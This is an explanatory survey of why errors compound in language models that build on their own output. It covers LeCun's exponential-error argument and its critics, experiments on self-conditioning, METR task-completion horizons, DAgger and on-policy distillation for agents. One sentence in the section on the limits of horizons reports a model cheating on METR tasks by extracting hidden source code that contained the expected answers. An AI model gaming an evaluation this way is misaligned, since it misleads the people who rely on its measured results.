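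The shape of the graph also affects whether next-token training works. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces the star with a binary tree, in which the path keeps branching and the previous node no longer determines the next. Models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50 percent accuracy on a star with two paths but began to learn on the trees. A task with more decisions can be easier to learn because the shortcut no longer works and the model learns about planning from every step.

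Training a model to predict several tokens at once does not reliably prevent this failure. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that predicted four tokens ahead failed on graphs with five paths of five nodes each, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved every test graph. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly 100 percent accuracy on all the star graphs tested, using a model trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token.

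The original experiments therefore show that next-token training can miss an easy solution, but not that it usually does. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the task as a minimal adversarial example, meaning one built to make this kind of training fail. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models and say it is unclear whether ordinary text causes the same problem. They speculate that the problem might affect plot twists, which a writer has to plan before writing the scenes leading up to them. As a remedy, they suggest training models on worked reasoning that precedes the answer. A model that first writes the path backward from the goal can then look up the first step like any other.

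## Language models that continue from their own output

A language model that gets the first step right must still build on its own output. Researchers call models that generate text this way autoregressive. In a March 2023 debate at New York University, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this property makes them bound to fail on long answers.

### A fixed chance of error at every token

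LeCun's argument starts with e, the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slide assumed that errors are independent and gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1 percent, a 100-token answer is correct 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. In posts copied on the wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun added that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. He proposed solving it with a model that writes fluently without being autoregressive.

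Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that in a 2024 interview LeCun called independence a strong assumption.

### When the error rate varies

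Independence matters less than it seems. Let h_t be the probability of an error at token t if all the tokens before it were right. Then, by the chain rule,

P(correct) = (1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − h_n)

whether or not errors are independent. Success decays exponentially if h_t always stays above some fixed positive level. If h_t starts at 1 percent and halves every 100 tokens, however, the probability of a correct answer never falls below about 23 percent, no matter how long the answer is.

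Error rates also differ between questions. Suppose a model makes no errors on the easy half of its questions and gets 2 percent of tokens wrong on the hard half. Its average error rate is 1 percent, so the formula predicts that 0.7 percent of its 500-token answers will be correct. In fact, 50 percent will be correct, because the model gets all the easy questions right. Mixing easy and hard questions can only raise the success rate above what the formula gives for the average e.

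The log-loss guarantee from Foster and colleagues also conflicts with a fixed e. If the source's texts are always correct, the probability that the model writes an incorrect one is at most the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over texts and the source's. Under the conditions of the guarantee, this distance need not grow as the texts get longer. LeCun's claim that some error always remains is more plausible when the model cannot match its source exactly, or when the source contains mistakes, as the internet does.

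### Few decisions and many wordings

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens carry little risk. They divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, and n − k others that grammar and the surrounding words largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

They expect e_non to approach zero as context builds up, so that success depends mainly on k. The table shows the probability of a correct text if e_key is 1 percent and e_non is zero:

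| Number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens (LeCun's formula) | 0.004% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 9% of tokens | 40% | 0.01% | about 0 |
| Square root of the text's length | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| Never more than 50 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

As evidence, Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. But a fixed share still produces exponential decay, though at a lower rate. Decay is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which they hypothesize. They also argue that this number must be practically bounded in some tasks, because one method discards 99 percent of the context with little loss of accuracy. But the 1 percent that the method keeps is also a fixed share, so it grows in proportion to the text.

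Concentrating the same number of errors on fewer tokens doesn't help either. If a model gets 1 percent of all tokens wrong and every error falls on the 9 percent that are key, then e_key is 11 percent. The probability of a correct text of 1,000 tokens is then about 1 in 40,000, slightly worse than with evenly spread errors. The reply works only if the model makes fewer serious errors in total. Arbuzov and colleagues call their model a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k, e_key and e_non together on one benchmark.

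Another common reply is that many wordings are acceptable. A forum reply, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, adds that text unlike the training data can still be coherent and true. Both points are right, but LeCun's definition already allows for them, since a synonym keeps the answer within the set of correct answers. They don't change the formula, though they are reasons to think that e is much smaller than the rate at which a model's tokens differ from a reference text.

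Arbuzov and colleagues also point to majority voting, in which a model attempts a problem several times and the most common answer is used. This raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points without further training. Voting works there because the attempts fail in different places, but it helps little when the model lacks a fact that every attempt needs.

### Whether later text can undo an error

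LeCun's formula gives the probability that a text contains no error at all. For a calculation, only the final answer may matter. Miranda therefore suggests a rival model in which a text can leave the right track and return to it. If it leaves with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, the probability of being on track after many steps approaches

r / (r + e)

When e is 1 percent and r is 10 percent, this is 91 percent for a text of any length. When r is zero, the model reduces to LeCun's formula. In the quotation-mark example, only a second error could restore the right labels, so r equaled e and accuracy fell to one half.

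A program that checks each step makes recovery much easier. If it catches every error immediately and the model retries that step, 1,000 steps with a 1 percent error rate take about 1,010 single-step attempts. If the program can check only the finished text, the model needs about 23,000 attempts at the whole text on average. Miranda proposes to test which formula better fits the success rates of models that work with a proof checker, but reports no results.

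Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives exponential decay without assuming independence. The paper measures the distance d between the model's text so far and a reference answer, and accepts the text as long as d stays within a tolerance. If every new token has a probability of at least ε of exceeding the tolerance by itself, then

P(text of L tokens is acceptable) ≤ exp(−εL)

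The proof assumes that extending two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an error. It also assumes that each new error adds to the earlier ones.

Whether these assumptions hold depends on what d measures. Suppose a model writes "7 × 8 = 54. No, that's wrong, it's 56." If d counts wrong tokens, the 54 still counts after the correction. If d compares the current answer with the right one, it rises after the first sentence and returns to zero after the second, which violates the proof's assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a model that corrects its working and is scored on its final answer, but it does apply when an error takes effect at once, such as a mistake in an email the model has already sent.

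The condition on ε is also demanding because it has to hold at every token, so ε can be no larger than the chance of a fatal error at the safest token. If that chance is one in a million, the theorem allows a success rate as high as 99 percent for a text of 10,000 tokens. The theorem is compatible with most of the risk lying in a few decisions.

Majumdar acknowledges that paraphrases cause no drift if d compares meanings, and that a perfect checker that corrects the text resets the drift to zero. Majumdar argues that checkers help more with code, where many errors are local, than with poetry, where quality depends on the whole poem. The paper's illustration shows how strongly tokens within short outputs depend on each other, which is only indirect evidence of how errors spread.

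The paper's other limit is a ceiling on reliability caused by missing information, not by accumulating errors. No model can determine from a prompt what the prompt does not specify, even if the answer is a single word.

### How much error accumulated in GPT-2

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, tried to measure directly how errors accumulate in generated text. They adopted the worst case of T²ε from imitation learning. They then had a small version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, served as the expert. They compared the two models' next-token probabilities after texts the small model had written and after real texts.

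Total error grew almost in proportion to the square of the text's length, which the researchers take as confirmation of the theory. But the accumulation was modest. When the model always chose its most probable token, its total error was 61 percent higher than it would have been without accumulation, compared with 512 times as high in the worst case for 512 tokens.

When the model drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, the excess was only 39 percent, and the text repeated itself far less. Both cases used the same model, so perplexity, the usual measure of prediction quality on real text, was identical and could not reveal the difference. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and the stand-in for the expert was another GPT-2.

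### A running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same formula as LeCun but drew a more hopeful conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a desired success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
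|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the achievable task ten times as long, although a test of single steps shows a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. When p is close to 1, the task length H at 50 percent success is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

To test whether real models follow this formula, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number, adds that to the running total and reports the new total. It must answer without writing out any working.

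The tested models had 4 to 32 billion parameters and came from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain an error. Reaching that point by turn 15 corresponds to an average error rate of about 4.5 percent per turn.

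The models stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. The full task, which combined looking up numbers with keeping the total, was clearly harder. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns even though their first-turn accuracy was hardly better, so a short test would have missed most of the difference between larger and smaller models.

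### Errors that invite more errors

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Earlier mistakes therefore didn't count against later turns, and under LeCun's assumptions this accuracy should have stayed level.

The decline in accuracy could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length explains part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

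Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a history free of errors, but got worse as the share of planted errors rose. The assumption of independent errors was too optimistic on this task.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is training a model to produce the most likely continuation. In ordinary text, a page full of wrong sums suggests a careless writer, so the next sum is probably wrong too. This resembles self-delusion in the box game, since the model treats its own outputs as evidence about an author. The experiment clearly shows the effect of planted errors but does not test this explanation.

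The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. The models' makers trained them to reason this way with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own outputs and may make it favor successful outputs over likely continuations. Alternatively, the models may ignore their earlier answers, since the software deletes old reasoning from the conversation and the new reasoning did not refer back to previous totals.

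Other results also suggest that models improve by ignoring their earlier errors. Showing ordinary models only the most recent turns reduced the effect. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove it when their history contained faulty working. Instructions to check earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the checking filled the context window, and reasoning models made arithmetic errors while checking. Majority voting helped only slightly, although it works well on school mathematics.

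### Tests from 2026

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that, unlike the running sum, a written counter that went up by one each turn stayed accurate. Long runs therefore don't make models fail at every repeated operation, and the difficulty of each step matters.

Reasoning doesn't always protect a model from earlier mistakes. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, placed failed attempts in the context of 11 models and tested them on eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10 to 20 percent, and the new attempts contained errors similar in structure to the old ones. The drop remained when the models received outside feedback, and even when they correctly recognized an attempt as wrong.

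*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports the same tendency in ten models, including some of the most capable. The more failures the context contained, the more likely a model was to repeat them. This happened even when the wrong answers were drawn at random and the models could solve the problems without those answers in the context.

These results are compatible with those from the running sum, where a model can ignore its earlier answers and work out the new total from the words and the dictionary. A failed attempt at the same problem is harder to ignore because it contains a method the model can copy. Reasoning probably helps most when the model can start afresh from reliable information.

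Self-correction is less dependable without such information. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of systems for long tasks, concludes that models that rely only on their own judgment do not reliably improve their reasoning and can make it worse. The survey also discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to find. If that is right, a lower error rate e could come with a lower recovery rate r.

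### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. METR times people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, runs each model six times per task, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80 percent.

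*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50 percent horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to second-hand figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update gives a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

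This growth is consistent with LeCun's formula. If the number of steps is proportional to human working time, going from 30 seconds to 12 hours requires an error rate 1,440 times lower, and the formula doesn't rule out a rate that low. But the growth is strong evidence against the practical conclusion that e must stay too high for long tasks.

The formula also mispredicts how success rates change with task length. Under a constant error rate, the 80 percent horizon should be 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon, and doubling the length of a task should square the success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of only 18 percent. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) summarizes success rates that OpenAI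 released for its agents on its own research work. In March 2026, the agents completed 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13 percent of those that would take four to eight. By the autumn, these shares had risen to 46 and 35 percent.

| Quantity | Known value used for the prediction | Constant error rate predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, task length at 50% success | 25 minutes at 80% | 78 minutes | 137 minutes |
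| OpenAI's agents in March, success on 4–8 hours | 23% on 2–4 hours | 5% | 13% |
| OpenAI's agents in autumn, success on 4–8 hours | 46% on 2–4 hours | 21% | 35% |

In all three cases, success declines more slowly with length than a constant error rate predicts. Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain this even if the models don't correct their own errors. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases when monitoring training runs but in only 25 percent when writing code for running models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

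### Limits of the horizons

The horizons are imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee notes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR gives no 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 percent success rate gives no information about reliable performance. The 80 percent horizon only partly addresses this objection, since an agent that fails one time in five still needs supervision.

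METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, because they come with full instructions and a program can score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

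Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. One difference, that very few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes, bears directly on LeCun's third assumption. An agent can usually run its program, read the error message and try again. The horizons are therefore good evidence that models can complete long tasks when errors are easy to fix, but much weaker evidence about tasks in which a single error is final.

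METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a long task in its sense is more than a long series of steps. The running sum is closer to LeCun's argument in this respect, because each step is easy and only the number of steps varies.

### How much next-token training can explain

The models with long horizons learned through reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction, and METR runs them with software that lets them use tools. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to such tools and to programs that check the output. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterward, and links the faster growth to spending on reinforcement learning. Neither explanation is based on an experiment that adds one factor at a time.

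Sinha and colleagues compared models more directly by giving them many words at once and finding the longest list each could add up in a single reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed only a few steps, while R1, its version trained to reason, managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, which corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps if the error rate is constant. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1 could also write out its working, which considerably improved ordinary models' results too.

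Simply showing a model how to fix errors seems to achieve less. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into worked solutions and used supervised learning to train models to notice and correct them. This brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. The models' own errors differed from the artificial ones, and even when a model noticed its error, it often repeated it. *Pigeonholing* reports better results from planting errors in the context during reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own continuation and earns a reward if the answer is right. This made models much more robust to bad contexts, though not immune.

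## Training on the states the learner reaches itself

Recordings of an expert contain few mistakes, so the learner sees few examples of how to recover from one. Shifting the camera images or adding noise to the expert's actions supplies some of the missing states. A more direct remedy is to let the learner act during training and find out what it should have done in the states it reaches. DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, asks the expert for those correct actions.

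### The procedure

DAgger first trains a policy on ordinary recordings of the expert. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of these states.
3. Add the states and the expert's answers to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

In the first step, the learner's own actions take effect, so if it steers a car toward the edge of the road, the car keeps going that way. The expert's answers show how to steer back from each point along the path. After the last round, one tests all the policies and keeps the best.

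A variant of the method lets the expert make some of the decisions during data collection, so that poor early policies don't fill the data with unhelpful states. The expert's share of the decisions shrinks each round.

### Why one of the policies must do well

Each new policy reaches different states, so it isn't obvious that the rounds ever settle down. The proof borrows from online learning, in which a learner repeatedly commits to a policy and only then finds out how that round scores it. Let π₁, …, π_N be the policies from N rounds. Round i scores any policy π by its average error on the states that πᵢ reaches:

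ℓᵢ(π) = E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(πᵢ)

Let ε_N be the average score, over all rounds, of the best single policy in the class, chosen with hindsight. The regret γ_N is how much worse the learner did:

γ_N = (1/N) · (ℓ₁(π₁) + … + ℓ_N(π_N)) − ε_N

Each term ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is a policy's error on the states it reaches itself, which is the error that matters in use. These errors average ε_N + γ_N, and the lowest error can't exceed the average, so at least one policy has an error of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states.

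A method is no-regret if its γ_N goes to zero as the rounds continue. DAgger is no-regret if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves like a bowl, so a small change in the data moves the best policy only a little. After round i, that round's data makes up 1/i of the total, so a policy trained without it does only about 1/i worse on it than one trained with it. The average of 1/i is 0.18 over 20 rounds and 0.0075 over 1,000.

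Combining this with the theorem on recoverable mistakes gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + (a constant)

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. On the road with wide shoulders (T = 1,000 and u = 5), an ε_N of 0.001 again limits the extra cost to 5 steps, plus the constant.

This guarantee requires on the order of uT rounds, which is thousands in this example, and more if each round contains only a few runs. The experiments used 20 rounds. The theorem explains why the method can work, but it doesn't predict how quickly.

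### What the guarantee takes for granted

The bound is useful only if ε_N is small, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. One policy has to fit the expert's answers in all the collected states, which is harder than fitting the expert's own runs because it includes recovering from the learner's mistakes. A small driving model may have to give up some accuracy in the middle of the road to learn what to do at the edge. If the expert acts on something the learner can't see, ε_N stays high no matter how many rounds are run.

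Querying the expert does not remove every obstacle to learning from a misspecified class, since the lower bound of order H from Rohatgi and colleagues also covers methods that do so. On the cliff road, u can be as large as T, so DAgger's guarantee is no better than quadratic. Neural networks also violate the assumption of strong convexity, so the argument motivates using DAgger with them but does not prove that its guarantee holds.

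The expert has to say what it would do in thousands of states it would never have reached itself. The policy also has to act before it is fully trained, which may be harmless in a game but not in traffic. Noise injection avoids this risk because the expert stays in control, although the noise itself has to be safe.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A person supplied the correct steering. The learner was a linear controller that chose a steering angle five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 images.

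With ordinary cloning, training on more of the person's laps did not reduce falls. The laps were all very similar and showed no recoveries. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15. An earlier method called SMILe, which picks at random among several policies while driving, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its recordings contained no example of Mario standing right in front of one. The cloned policy regularly got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but they learned from the expert's answers how to get free. The best version covered an average distance of about 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long. It let the expert make half of the decisions in the second round, a quarter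 in the third, and so on. Leaving all decisions after the first round to the learner gave almost the same result, 2,980.

The third task was reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82 percent right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6 percent when the classifier trained on the true previous letter, and to 85.5 percent when it trained on its own guesses with DAgger. The gain from DAgger was small, probably because only a small part of the input depends on earlier guesses.

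These tasks suited the method because failures did no damage. The handwriting task also needed no further expert labeling, because the correct letter doesn't depend on the classifier's earlier guesses.

### A teacher that scores the student's own text

With language models, the expert can be another model. In on-policy distillation, a small model (the student) writes an answer, and a stronger one (the teacher) gives its own next-token probabilities at every position of that answer. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits the method to Agarwal and colleagues in 2024. Write p for the student's probabilities, q for the teacher's, x for the prompt and y for the answer. Training minimizes

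E[ Σ D_KL( p(· | x, earlier tokens of y) ‖ q(· | x, earlier tokens of y) ) ], with y drawn from p

where the sum runs over the positions in the answer. By the chain rule, this equals the KL divergence of the student's distribution over whole answers from the teacher's.

Ordinary distillation on the teacher's texts minimizes the same kind of divergence with p and q exchanged. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters most when it can't. Suppose a teacher solves a problem by method A or method B, about equally often, and writes nonsense once in 1,000 attempts. A student is too small to copy this and can learn only one of two behaviors:

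| Student's behavior | Divergence on the teacher's texts | Divergence on the student's own texts |
|---|---|---|
| Always method A | Infinite | 0.69 |
| Method A 40%, method B 40%, nonsense 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Training on the teacher's texts selects the second behavior, which produces nonsense one time in five, because the first behavior gives no probability to half of what the teacher writes. Training on the student's own texts selects the first behavior, which is always sensible but never uses method B.

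The exact divergence takes a lot of computation, as *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) notes, because it covers the whole vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer requires 150 million teacher probabilities. One can instead compare only the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability, for instance the top 16 in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026).

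The version that needs the least compute scores only the token the student generated. It is also the most common version, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). The score is log q − log p, where q is the teacher's probability for the token and p is the student's. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) uses this score as a reward. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely.

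The shortcuts can miss what the student most needs to learn. If the right token isn't among the student's top 16, a loss restricted to those 16 provides no training signal for it. The teacher may also be less reliable on the student's text than on its own. Cheng and colleagues found that failed attempts in the context lower a model's performance, and a teacher reading a student's flawed reasoning is in a similar position.

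### Handing over to the expert midway

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to software agents, which are language models that fix a bug by reading files, running commands and editing code over up to 80 turns.

Lauffer and colleagues first measured how far a cloned student drifts from its expert. The students had 7 and 32 billion parameters and had learned from runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model made 50 runs on ten problems. An embedding model converted the complete history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers then computed the Fréchet distance between the student's histories and the expert's, which compares the means and spreads of two sets of points.

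The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and rose more slowly after that. It stayed very low between different samples of the expert's runs. This is good evidence that the histories grow apart, although each estimate of spread used only ten runs, far too few for 4,096 dimensions. The distance also doesn't distinguish a mistake from a different but equally good way of working.

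To train on such histories, they let the student start a run and replaced it with the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert received the history in its own format, with no hint that another model had produced it, and continued to the end of the run. In one example, the student spent 29 turns reading the same few files without finding the bug. The expert then found the bug and wrote and tested a fix.

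DAgger collects only one expert action at a time, so nobody can tell whether that action would have led to success. Here the expert completes the task, and unit tests can check the result. Lauffer and colleagues kept only the runs that passed all tests. They also excluded the student's turns from the training loss (masking), so that the new model learned to continue from the student's mistakes without learning to make them. With these changes, DAgger's no-regret guarantee no longer applies.

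On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the method brought relative gains over ordinary cloning of 14 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13 percent for the larger one. Results for the larger model were as follows, with the 34.4 percent calculated from the reported difference of 23 problems:

| Runs used to train the 32-billion-parameter student further | Problems solved |
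|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same, without masking the student's turns | 31.8% |
| The same, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The 13 percent gain is the increase from 34.4 to 39.0. If the two scores are independent samples, the difference is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could account for part of it. But the mixed data also beat a larger number of pure expert runs, so chance is less likely to explain the whole gain.

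SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed, as The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4 percent of these had tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, also rates the benchmark as flawed. These flaws affect the comparison between training methods less than the absolute scores, because the models shared a base model and were scored with the same tests.

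The last two rows of the table show how harmful a student's own behavior can be as training data. Without masking, almost all of the gain disappeared. Training only on its own successful runs made the larger student much worse, and the smaller one gained little or nothing.

Repetition was a separate problem that the tests did not reliably catch. In some runs that passed all the tests, the agent had repeated the same action or read files in small pieces for dozens of turns. Lauffer and colleagues removed any run with three identical actions or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. This filter removed only 8.5 percent of the runs for the smaller model. But with those runs left in, the model scored 11 percent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of problems, compared with 17 percent when they were removed and 13.3 percent before the extra training.

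It is less clear that the corrections taught the agents to recover. After training on expert runs alone, the larger model got stuck in a loop in 50 percent of the runs where it submitted no fix, according to a language model that classified the failures. With corrections in the training data, the share was 52 to 54 percent. The filter may be partly responsible, since it keeps only the mistakes from which the expert recovered. The student's recorded turns also go out of date as training changes the student, so a long project would need fresh runs.

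### Reward in place of answers

Reinforcement learning also trains on the learner's own states, but it needs no expert. It maximizes the expected total reward

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H], over runs in which π itself chooses the actions

Since π generates the runs, it trains on the same states it will reach in use, as long as the training environment behaves like the real one. But a reward contains much less information than an expert's answers. A teacher can score each of 1,000 tokens in an answer, while a final grade only shows whether the whole answer was right.

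GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, has the model answer each prompt several times and favors the answers that scored above their group's average. If all the answers fail, they score the same and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts succeeds for 28 percent of prompts. With a 0.1 percent chance, this falls to 3 percent. So reinforcement learning usually needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and imitation is a convenient way to get one.

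When the task is a conversation, the environment includes a user, and training at scale requires a simulated one. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to tutor a simulated student in mathematics and to edit documents with a simulated user. They compared training on fixed conversation logs with training in live conversations. The editing score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a target text:

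| Training | Mathematics, correct final answers | Editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Reward on fixed logs | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Live, with an ordinary simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Live, with a calibrated simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

Having the model act in live conversations during training helped in mathematics. In editing, it made the model worse than no training at all until the researchers improved the simulator. They report that the ordinary simulator often accepted wrong answers or gave away the right one. Giving away the answer seems the likelier cause of the harm, because the reward depended on the final text and not on the simulator's approval, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

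Wang and colleagues also prove that a simulator's errors can be as harmful as a policy's. If δ is the simulator's average error per turn and R is the largest reward per turn, then over H turns the expected reward in simulation can differ from the real one by up to about RδH²/2. So on-policy training in a simulator removes one distribution shift but can introduce another of the same order.

The paper describes calibrating the simulator on human conversations, but the training conversations came from a larger language model playing the user. The results show that a better simulator helps, but not how the model would perform with people.

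### Whether models that act well predict less well

The student that always chose method A had become more reliable by giving up half of the teacher's behavior. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in chat models. It compared models tuned by RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer) with their base models, which had learned only to predict text.

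The tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo predicted the next token less well than the untuned versions on all nine collections of text, from web pages and news to chat conversations. They remained worse after researchers trained both the tuned and untuned versions further on the same collections, so the decline wasn't just a difference in style that a little more training would correct.

On their own output, by contrast, the tuned models gave their most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. When Li and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60 percent of a tuned model's answers, nearly twice the share for the base model. The shared phrases tended to come in the same order.

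Li and colleagues argue that the trade-off may be fundamental. To carry out a long plan, an agent has to make its own future predictable, while a good predictor has to preserve the uncertainty in other people's texts. With limited capacity, a model can't be best at both. The argument offers an explanation for the outlines, but it doesn't show that current models are near such a limit. A model could in principle be certain about its own answers and uncertain about a stranger's, if it could tell from the context whose text it was predicting.

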